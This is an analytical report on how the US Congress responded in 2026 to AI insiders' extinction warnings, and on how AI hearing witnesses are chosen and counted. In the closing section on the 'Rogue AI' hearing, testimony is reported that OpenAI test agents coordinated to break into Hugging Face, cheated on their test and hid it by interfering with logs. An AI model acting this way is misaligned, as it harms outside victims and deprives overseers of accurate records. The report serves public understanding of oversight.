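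The objection is strong against Hubinger's 10% figure, which he cannot measure in any existing AI system, but much weaker against his other claims. Whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence is a fact about the company today, and the head of its alignment team is as good a witness to it as anyone. Insiders can also report how fast their unreleased models are improving and how much of the work AI now does. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, had become "just a daily fact". A committee could ask insiders about all of this, under oath if it wished, without asking them to estimate the odds of extinction.

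The Post's reasoning also applies to people who are confident that society will adapt, since they have no special knowledge of future machines either. It supports uncertainty, which alone doesn't justify waiting. Amjad Masad, whose software company Replit uses Anthropic's models, is one industry figure who expects slower change. He told Mint's columnist in *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* that bottlenecks would take years to solve.

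Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This was a real sacrifice, since some investors thought Anthropic might go public at a value of $2 trillion. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which could gain from the belief that AI is immensely powerful. In November the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, noted that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity, which removes most of the concern about a financial motive.

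The premise does not apply to everyone who agreed with him. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, and so presumably their shares. They still took some risk, because few companies want their scientists discussing human extinction just before a stock offering.

### Whom the alarm serves

Talking Points Memo's *Inside a Perfect Storm* reports that many observers had long seen extinction warnings as part of the AI industry's hype. Sacks still suspected that the warnings were a bid for favorable rules, and by August 2026 he was calling a plan for federal testing of new models a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses.

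One test of the theory is what the speakers ask for. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving AI models. Such a ban would hurt any company whose share price depends on rapid progress, though it might also protect the leading companies' position if it applied to every developer. The theory fits the companies better than it fits Coxon. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and others have publicly welcomed sensible rules while privately warning against steps they consider too burdensome.

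AI companies' chief executives do not consistently sound the alarm. The blogger So8res, a harsh critic of Anthropic, complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that when Anderson Cooper asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". That seems hard to reconcile with the idea that companies use extinction warnings as a sales pitch. But Amodei had said the year before that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", so his public statements are weak evidence either way.

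Sacks and Cruz shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision was his own. Even if a nonprofit had helped with publicity, that would not affect whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence, and Hubinger had confirmed that it has none.

Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Coxon left the industry, while Hubinger still works on the problem inside it. Anthropic defends its choice to keep developing AI by arguing that if careful companies slow down, less careful ones may catch up and make everyone less safe. An insider's warning is therefore better evidence about the danger than about which law to pass.

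The people who spoke up may not represent their colleagues. Anthropic's founders set it up to be more safety-conscious than OpenAI, so it attracts people who were already worried, and safety researchers are the most worried. The 1,100 people who signed the July letter asked for ways to slow development, but signing it did not mean endorsing Coxon's forecast. An anonymous survey across several companies could easily check Marks's claim that senior staff are the most concerned, and it would include people who don't want to argue on X.

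### Officials who were not persuaded

On September 10 President Trump told reporters at a Dallas airport that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. He feared China taking the lead, and said the country would be in a "very bad position" if it lost the AI race, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. Speaker Johnson accepted the need for guardrails but also said the country must not lose its edge. A Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

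A committee's ranking member, a Democrat, told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that visitors who made such "extreme predictions" usually became less believable as a result. The insiders' supporters believe a claim because of the speaker's credentials, while this lawmaker doubts a speaker who makes an extreme claim. That is a sensible shortcut for someone who meets many lobbyists, but it rewards people for understating what they believe. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers already do so in the press while admitting their fear in private. A legislator who uses the shortcut will hear mostly moderate predictions and may conclude that experts believe them.

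Views like this one matter because chairs choose the subjects of hearings, and ranking members often become chairs when their party wins control, as the Democrats did that November. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, but only so that it could "do that work for me".

### Why Congress reacted in September

Several explanations compete, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | When the cause appeared | What it predicts | What happened |
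|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | July 2026 | Alarm in July, mostly about hacking | Some alarm in July and August, far more in September |
| New speakers | September 8, 2026 | A jump that week, and similar jumps after earlier resignations | The jump came, but earlier resignations had little effect |
| Voter anger over data centers | February and March 2026 | A gradual build-up, focused on electricity and land | House leaders did take up data centers, but other members talked about extinction |
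| Companies' calls for rules | 2023, and again in September 2026 | Proposals close to what companies wanted | Some were close, but others would ban superintelligence |

The timing suggests that new evidence was not the only reason the debate changed. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach on September 9, seven weeks after the company had publicly admitted it and one day after Coxon's post. Still, the breach was an actual incident that people could connect to Coxon's claims, and earlier warnings had lacked one.

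The messenger's credibility does not explain the change either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon with people who had said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. If credentials drove the reaction, Hinton should have caused the largest one. Unlike most of the others, Coxon had the public agreement of a senior scientist still at the company, who attached a number to it.

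Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Americans were evenly split on them in polls until February and March 2026, when majorities turned against them. By September, 71% or more opposed having one nearby, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Public anger gave politicians a reason to criticize the industry that they had lacked in 2024, which helps explain why Leike's post that year had little effect. But it does not explain why members talked about extinction rather than electricity, or why British politicians joined in. A former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence within about two days of the 2026 post.

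AI companies were also asking for regulation. OpenAI said that same week that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote on September 9 that "the AI policy window is open, for now". Executives had asked for regulation since 2023, so these requests alone cannot explain a sudden change. But they made it easier for members of Congress to act, because opponents could not easily call a safety rule an attack on an industry that was asking for one. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, made this argument against Johnson.

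Chance probably played a part. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible each time people repeat it. A cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. The most plausible account is that the breach and the anger over data centers prepared Congress, the companies made it easier to act, and the post set off a reaction that some other event might have set off later. One episode cannot show how much each contributed.

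### What had lasted by December

The attention lasted longer than a news cycle. Sanders told the Senate in the first week of December that AI was a national emergency, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt the most advanced AI development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Insiders have since testified under oath in New York.

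The warnings had not led to agreement on a remedy. The bills in Congress did not share a settled set of main provisions, and the companies' agreement with the White House was voluntary. Members had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. Trump still opposed anything that might slow the industry, and he could veto any bill that passed.

AI was also not the main issue in the midterm elections. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people toward work on AI risk, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth cause of the backlash that gave Democrats both chambers. On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mainly about whether advanced chips might have reached China. Huang had resigned in November and returned within weeks.

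## Who is called to testify and how to count them

Jacob Coxon reached Congress through a post on X, but speaking at a hearing requires an invitation. AI panels usually have only three or four seats, so advocates watch who gets them. The usual complaint is that the technology industry gets too many. Whether that is true depends on who counts as the industry, and reasonable definitions put its share of the same witnesses between 38% and 67%.

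### Representation and influence

A group is represented on a panel if some witness can speak for it, but witnesses do this in different ways. An elected union president speaks for members who can choose someone else next time. A driver who lost work to a robotaxi knows what other drivers are going through, but they didn't choose the driver to speak for them. A law professor who defends rejected job applicants wasn't chosen by them and hasn't shared their experience, but may argue their case better than anyone else in the room. Witness counts usually leave out these differences and record only the witness's employer.

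Influence is the power to change what legislators believe or do. A witness can have none, for example when members put every question to a famous executive on the same panel. Someone who doesn't testify can still have influence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia turned down an invitation to a Senate hearing in June 2026, but Senator Elizabeth Warren complained at the hearing that he had flown to China on the president's plane.

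### The usual mix of witnesses

AI panels look unusual only when compared with the panels committees normally call. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018. It sorts all but 3% of the witnesses into 18 types by organization. The table shows the ten types most relevant here.

| Type of witness | Example | Share |
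|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Department of Defense | 25.0% |
| State and local government | A mayor | 10.6% |
| Congress itself | Congressional Budget Office | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | Veterans of Foreign Wars | 9.4% |
| Corporations | Ford | 8.9% |
| Think tanks and universities | MIT | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | Environmental Defense Fund | 7.5% |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Commerce | 6.5% |
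| Citizens without an organization | A resident | 2.8% |
| Labor unions | AFL-CIO | 2.3% |

These figures come to about ten witnesses per hearing. House committees now hear about a fifth as many witnesses as they did in the late 1970s, when nearly 30,000 people testified in a single two-year Congress.

House committees call more witnesses, and a wider range of them, when considering a particular bill than in exploratory hearings. Hearings on bills have larger shares of witnesses from unions, trade associations and membership groups, while exploratory hearings have larger shares of federal officials, researchers and corporations. Ban and colleagues think that a committee considering a bill also wants to learn who will support or oppose it.

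Who testifies in the House depends less on which party has the majority than on whether the president belongs to that party. Under Democratic majorities, the House hears from more unions and fewer trade associations, but researchers and federal officials make up about the same share of witnesses. When the majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of federal officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, mostly in the subjects the president stresses in State of the Union speeches. The share of researchers rises by two points, from an average of about 9%.

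Who testifies also depends on having staff who know whom to call. In 1995 House Republicans closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technologies. The Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee had used the office most, and researchers' share of their witnesses then fell by about a quarter compared with other committees. Two committees are weak evidence for a general rule, but both now handle AI.

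Ban and colleagues also tried to measure how much analysis each type of witness supplies. They counted words associated with reasoning in House testimony and found the highest proportion among federal officials and researchers, and the lowest among ordinary citizens and religious groups. The gap was about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. The method is crude, since a parent who reads out the messages a chatbot sent to a child would probably score low, even though the committee can check that evidence.

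### The research each party hears

Witnesses also bring research into the record by citing it in their prepared statements. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents and in 191,118 publications by think tanks with a clear political leaning, going back to 1995. They found that 5% to 6% of the papers appeared in both Democratic and Republican documents, compared with the 12% to 13% expected by chance, which they estimated by shuffling the party labels.

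The parties differ in more than the subjects they work on. Two think tanks, one on each side, wrote about the minimum wage and cited 62 papers in total, only one of which appeared in both lists. The left-leaning institute cited research on who gains from a higher minimum, and the right-leaning one cited research on lost jobs. Documents from Democratic-run committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite any science as those from Republican-run committees. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times on average in the next Congress.

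In these figures, every document counts toward the party that runs the committee, even though the minority's witnesses supplied some of the citations. This probably makes the parties look more alike than they are.

The gap is especially wide in computer science. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that computer science papers had only 20% to 25% of the bipartisan citations expected by chance, compared with roughly half in economics. The congressional documents they studied predate ChatGPT, so the findings do not cover the present AI debate. But the papers that both parties cited tended to be older and were less likely to be preprints (papers released before journal review). Much AI research is recent and circulates as preprints, so a Republican and a Democratic witness on AI may well cite nothing in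 common.

### Three beliefs in six Senate hearings

The closest study of AI testimony so far is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It analyzes all six hearings in the "Oversight of AI" series, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recordings. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted three beliefs, which senators then adopted.

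The first belief is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of tools that might one day help cure cancer, though he admitted that current systems could not. The second is that AI's advance is inevitable. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle", and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third is that the US and China are rivals, with light regulation seen as the American approach and strict regulation as the Chinese one. Leach concludes that these beliefs drew attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage.

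Leach writes openly as a critic of the industry. She treats the term "AI" itself as promotion and draws on theorists who study how the powerful shape what other people think they want. She looked for beliefs of that kind and coded every passage alone, so her judgments cannot be compared with a second coder's. She gives examples of each belief but does not count how often it came up. Her method can show that senators and witnesses voiced these beliefs, but not that the beliefs dominated the hearings.

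The order of Leach's examples is also a problem for the claim that senators picked up the beliefs from witnesses. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Senator Chris Coons worried that month about China building Communist Party values into AI, eleven months before Rijul Gupta, who runs a deepfake-detection company, warned the subcommittee against the Chinese model of regulation. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin's praise of AI's potential, but he said it in his opening statement, before any witness had spoken. She also leaves out his next sentence, in which he called the danger "profound, as well", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

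Blumenthal's opening statement that day does not fit her conclusion about present harms either. He listed harms he said people had already seen, including housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice-cloning fraud, and proposed banning some uses of AI. Senators may still have absorbed the three beliefs from the industry through advertising, lobbying or the news before the hearings began, but the testimony is not enough to determine whether they did.

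Her best-supported point is that caveats got lost. Two months after Altman said that his systems could not yet help cure cancer, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The largest promise in the series came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach objects that he gave the senators no evidence for this figure. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, reaches a similar one by assuming that such AI would raise world income about tenfold.

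### Counting the same 21 people

Leach writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants", but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leaving out whole hearings cannot explain the difference of five, because each hearing had three or four witnesses and no combination of threes and fours adds up to five.

The figure of ten is easier to reconstruct. Eight people have "tech industry" as their only category: Altman, Dally, Gupta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Christina Montgomery of IBM, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and the heads of two more companies that work on synthetic voices or deepfake detection. Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, professors who had founded AI companies, have both academic and industry labels, which brings the total to ten. But Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher, also has an industry label, which would make eleven.

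Other entries in the appendix are also ambiguous. It describes Mitchell as a former Google scientist and as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which employed her when she testified. It lists David Evan Harris as an academic formerly in civil society, but he had also worked at Meta for several years, which is why he was on a panel of company insiders. The table counts the 21 under five rules.

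| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with technology industry as the only category | 8 | 38% |
| Anyone whose employer was a technology company at the time | 9 | 43% |
| Anyone from a business or trade association, including news media | 12 | 57% |
| Anyone with a present or past technology label in the appendix | 13 | 62% |
| The same, plus Harris | 14 | 67% |

An advocate who wants to say that the industry dominated the hearings can cite the last two rows, and an industry lobbyist can cite the first. Leach's ten of sixteen is 62.5%, almost the same share as thirteen of 21, but Leach describes all ten as "industry representatives". That label fits Altman but not William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticize its safety practices, or Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman when she was on OpenAI's board. A broad rule is useful for counting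 who has worked inside these companies but misleading for counting who defended them.

The narrower rules are also flawed because they treat the companies as if they all had the same interests. The three media witnesses came from businesses that wanted AI developers to pay for news, and companies that sell deepfake detection might gain from rules that would cost OpenAI money. The panels also differed widely in ways the average doesn't show, since everyone at the first hearing had an industry label and nobody at the hearing on journalism did.

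Under any of the rules, the witnesses in the series differed greatly from the usual mix. Sorted roughly as Ban and colleagues sort theirs, ten of the 21 witnesses (48%) came from corporations, compared with the usual 9%. Seven came from universities, a third of the total and about four times the usual share. None came from the federal government, normally the largest source, partly because many ordinary hearings review an agency's work or budget and no federal agency is in charge of AI. The series also had no union officials, and nobody testified mainly because an AI system had harmed them.

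### What the academics brought

The professors came from several disciplines and disagreed with one another. Bengio and Russell, both computer scientists, testified in July 2023 about how soon AI might escape human control. Blumenthal said at that hearing superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a prominent critic of current AI. Blumenthal introduced him as a scientist and entrepreneur who had founded two companies, one of which Uber had bought.

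Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators in September 2023 to resist the idea that AI is inevitable, and said that some uses, such as predictive policing, should be banned. Leach makes a similar argument but does not quote him. His testimony is a reason to doubt that the belief in AI's inevitability was as widely shared as her title suggests, although one dissenter on a panel with Microsoft and Nvidia may not have changed many minds.

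Mitchell was the only ethics researcher among the 21 witnesses. She had led Google's ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru until the company fired her. She appeared at the sixth and last hearing, which was about what insiders knew about the companies. Discrimination is the subject on which academics have documented the most harm, but she was the only witness who specialized in it, so senators who asked about bias at the other five hearings had to ask people with other expertise.

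Academics' industry ties vary too much for a yes-or-no label to capture. Bengio had cofounded Element AI, which a larger software company later bought. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis has no industry label in the appendix, but Facebook had helped fund a project he worked to launch at his university in 2017. At the journalism hearing, he disagreed with the other three witnesses and defended AI developers' right to learn from published news. This doesn't show whether the money affected his view, and he had argued for an open internet for many years. He would count as having industry ties under a rule based on past funding, but not under one based on jobs.

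### Speaking time and questions

If each of the 21 witnesses took the customary five minutes for an opening statement, the statements filled under two of the fifteen hours. Senators' speeches and questions, and the witnesses' answers, took up the rest. Each senator decides whom to question, about what, and when to cut off an answer, so groups with the same number of witnesses can end up giving very different amounts of testimony.

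At the first hearing, for example, Senator John Kennedy asked all three witnesses which reforms they would make. When Altman proposed an agency to license powerful AI models, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to run it. Earlier, during Blumenthal's opening round of questions, Marcus remarked that Altman had not said what his worst fear was, and Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". This became one of the best-known lines of the day, but a count of witnesses would not show that Marcus had prompted it.

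Written questions after a hearing roughly measure how much attention each witness received. Four senators sent questions to Altman, three to Marcus and two to Montgomery, though a simple headcount would include Altman and Montgomery as one industry witness each. Minutes of speaking time would be a better measure, but a witness under hostile questioning may speak for an hour without persuading anyone.

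Legislators' questions at hearings are often not requests for information. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* cites a classic study of the 1946 Senate hearings on price controls, which found that members only reinforced the views they brought with them. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, built a dataset of questions and answers from 16,130 hearings held over about twenty years. They trained software to guess a questioner's party from the words of the question alone, and it was right 59% of the time, eight points better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy ranged from little better than chance for some committees to more than 70% for others.

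So a legislator's question usually reveals only a little about their party. The transcripts stop in April 2022, and nobody has published the same analysis for hearings on generative AI. The closest is a study of the 2023 hearings by Chamber of Progress, a group that represents technology companies, which used AI for the analysis. According to *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and labor. Despite the group's ties to industry, the result matches what members of the two parties say elsewhere. If it is right, the same witness would spend a hearing discussing chips under a Republican chair and hiring software under a Democratic one.

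### Panels in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, four months after Republicans took control of the Senate, the Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025) lists four witnesses: Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave. All four came from companies that profit from the growth of AI, so every counting rule gives the same result for this hearing. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

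Altman had asked the Judiciary subcommittee for a licensing agency two years earlier. Now, according to *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he and the other three witnesses wanted Congress to take a hands-off approach. Counting witnesses by employer would put him in the same category at both hearings and miss the change in his message.

The executives agreed less when a member asked something specific. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to help develop AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025).

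In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on a federal law that would override state AI laws, known as preemption. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists the majority's three witnesses: Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center, a policy institute. None worked for a technology company, but all three argued for preemption, which large AI companies also wanted. The subcommittee's chair said it might be the last hearing before a markup, so he had a position to defend and picked witnesses who shared it. Frazier and Hartzog are both legal academics, but they argued before Congress for nearly opposite things.

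The Senate Banking Committee's panel in June 2026 was more varied. The committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association; David Feith of the Hudson Institute; Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute; and Sarah Myers West, who helps run AI Now, a research institute critical of the big technology companies. None of them came from a company. Flynn counts as an industry witness if trade associations are included, and others might too if donations to their institutes are considered, but the list gives only job titles, not donors.

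The witnesses' answers to questions distinguished them better than their titles did. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether they would support a government bailout of AI companies. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) reports that Myers West said no and Rinehart, from a conservative institute, said "Goodness no". Feith would not give a general answer, and Flynn said he had not seen a particular proposal. Feith, a former Trump administration official, also backed three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Nvidia opposed them. Warren asked Myers West what a crash in AI investment would do to families who own no AI stocks. That question suits a banking committee, but it meant that Myers West's institute, known for its work on surveillance and corporate power,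 appeared mainly as a source on debt.

Three days earlier, Warren had complained in a letter to the chair, Tim Scott, that the panel would include no Trump administration officials (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Their absence runs against the historical pattern, in which committees usually call more officials when one party holds both Congress and the White House. But that pattern is an average for House hearings, and a chair may also want to spare a friendly administration the minority's questions.

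On December 1, 2026, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is improving American lives. The House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026) lists as witnesses Gevorg Grigoryan, cofounder of Generate:Biomedicines, which uses AI to design drugs; Olivia Gámez Holzhaus, founder of the biotechnology company Rhodium Scientific; Donald Overton Jr., who heads the organization A11yVets; and the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao. None of them works for a company that sells general-purpose AI models. The two founders count as technology industry witnesses only if biotechnology companies count as part of that industry. Tao is another example of the problem of academic ties, because he published a paper with Google DeepMind researchers in 2025. A strict rule would have to count that paper as a conflict of interest, though few people would.

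| Panel | Companies | Trade associations | Universities | Policy institutes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House Judiciary, September 2025 (majority witnesses) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Senate Banking, June 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| House Science, December 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Six of the 15 witnesses, or 40%, came from companies, close to the narrow counts for the earlier series. But four of the six sat on one panel, and without that panel the share is two of the remaining 11. The four hearings are also not a random sample, and a different choice of four could easily give a different total, since Akin Gump counted four AI hearings in Congress in one September week.

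The change in subject may matter more than the change in witnesses. Blumenthal's series had "oversight" in its title and included hearings on election deepfakes and company insiders. The hearings listed here were framed around winning a race, the American dream and better lives. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes another hearing, "Less Hype, More Help", at which industry witnesses presented AI as a way to fill labor shortages and save lives. A chair who chooses such subjects has little reason to invite someone who studies wrongful arrests or loss of control.

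Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 with a Republican still in the White House, and the new committee chairs will choose the hearing titles. If the House follows its past pattern, its committees will call fewer federal officials and more researchers and union representatives.

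## Ways to reach legislators without testifying in public

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents that break into other people's computers. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, had no witness there, but it said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the preceding weeks, contact that a count of witnesses would miss.

People can also give information and arguments to legislators or their staff through private meetings, written submissions and paid lobbying, none of which appear on a witness list. Testifying can provide less access than these routes, since a witness may get five minutes and no questions while a lobbyist sees the same aide every month. A witness list also doesn't show whether a company volunteered to testify or came under threat of a subpoena.

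### The Senate's closed forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" to replace ordinary hearings. According to VentureBeat, he thought hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not work for a subject this complicated. He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* recounts that senators had already attended three briefings on AI that summer, the last of them classified. Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans then hosted nine forums between September and December, all closed to the press and public.

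Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests. The hosts wanted each forum to include AI developers and their suppliers, researchers, unions and civil rights leaders, but the mix varied. Ryan-Mosely, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, found that the guest list for the first forum heavily favored technology executives. Elon Musk spoke there about "civilizational risks". The AI auditing researcher Deborah Raji and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also attended. More than 70 artists who used generative AI complained to Schumer beforehand that companies dominated the conversation. He had invited the film studios' association and the screenwriters' union, but nobody who made art with the tools. According to Axios (2023), he replied that the group was "balanced and diverse".

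The second forum, on innovation, had 21 guests. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Steve Case alongside an AFL-CIO official and the head of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The last forum, on national security, also had 21 guests. Only three came from civil liberties groups or unions, and Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* called it perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, attended that forum as chair of a policy institute, so a count by current employer would not put him in the technology industry.

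The argument for closed meetings is that people speak more frankly without an audience. Jacob Coxon said that executives admit fears in private that they play down in the press. If so, senators may learn more from them off the record. Some information is also dangerous to publish, which is why Dario Amodei offered senators private briefings on biological weapons in 2023. One participant in the second forum told VentureBeat that it was a "good faith, bipartisan, constructive engagement", although invited participants have some reason to think well of the event.

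The format probably reduced this frankness. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that chief executives brought prepared remarks and that some senators objected to being unable to ask questions. Hearings already include prepared speeches, and a skeptical member can interrupt them.

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group, had opposed the closed format from the start. In June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice asked Schumer to open the meetings, release the briefing materials and consider people harmed by badly designed AI systems. They made the case again in November 2026, as Senate Democrats debated who should lead their new majority, in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg 2026). They wrote that executives had received extraordinary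 access while outsiders could not assess the executives' claims. The resulting report emphasized new funding, said little about safeguards and mentioned data centers once.

Their complaint that the Senate released no comprehensive public record is partly right. The Senate AI Working Group published a list of attendees with links to their written statements, so anyone can read what the guests planned to say. But it published no record of the discussion, so people outside the room can't check which claims other guests challenged, or whether an executive conceded something that the written statement left out.

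Hickok and Rotenberg also say that secrecy helped kill several AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. This is harder to believe, since Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held six public hearings on AI over roughly the same period, and no general AI law followed those either. Both writers have testified to Congress, Rotenberg dozens of times, so they would probably benefit from the system they recommend. But they also want the Senate to hear from workers, teachers, parents and people harmed by AI, who seldom have lobbyists to arrange private meetings.

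Critics of the industry hold closed meetings too. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16, 2026. The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), none of the largest developers was due to speak. Tegmark had also attended Schumer's second forum with investors and company executives.

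The objection to Schumer's forums also applies to this briefing. If Hinton gave senators an estimate of the odds of extinction, skeptics could not question it and reporters could not compare it with his earlier estimates. The closed format is easier to defend for Cotra, since an investigator may know security details that would help other attackers.

### An empty chair at the "Rogue AI" hearing

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said that he had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to its September 30 hearing and that Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived on Friday, five days before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The spokesperson also cited "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" involving both parties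 and both chambers. Five days is little time to prepare a chief executive for sworn testimony, but OpenAI had discussed AI safety in so many meetings that it could presumably have offered someone else.

Other AI executives also had access outside the hearing. The day before it, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met industry executives behind closed doors, and the White House announced voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". According to The Next Web, Johnson had already met one of the executives whom House Democrats wanted him to call for questioning that August.

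Five people testified under oath:

| Witness | Position | A main point |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Companies should disclose more about incidents and safeguards |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models | Outsiders should test models throughout their development |
| Paul Ohm | Law professor, Georgetown University | Developers should sometimes pay for damage without proof of fault |
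| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, an industrial security firm | AI makes familiar attacks faster and easier |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project, formerly at OpenAI | AI systems may soon build their successors with little supervision |

Painter gave the fullest account of the breach. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the intrusion "just an offshoot" of this larger effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

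That is much more than senators would have learned from a witness with a general opinion about AI. But Painter could speak only about what the agents did. Altman or a colleague could have told senators when OpenAI's staff first noticed the message board, who approved the test and what the company has changed since. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, notes that METR works with AI developers to study their models, which gives it inside knowledge but also makes it dependent on their cooperation.

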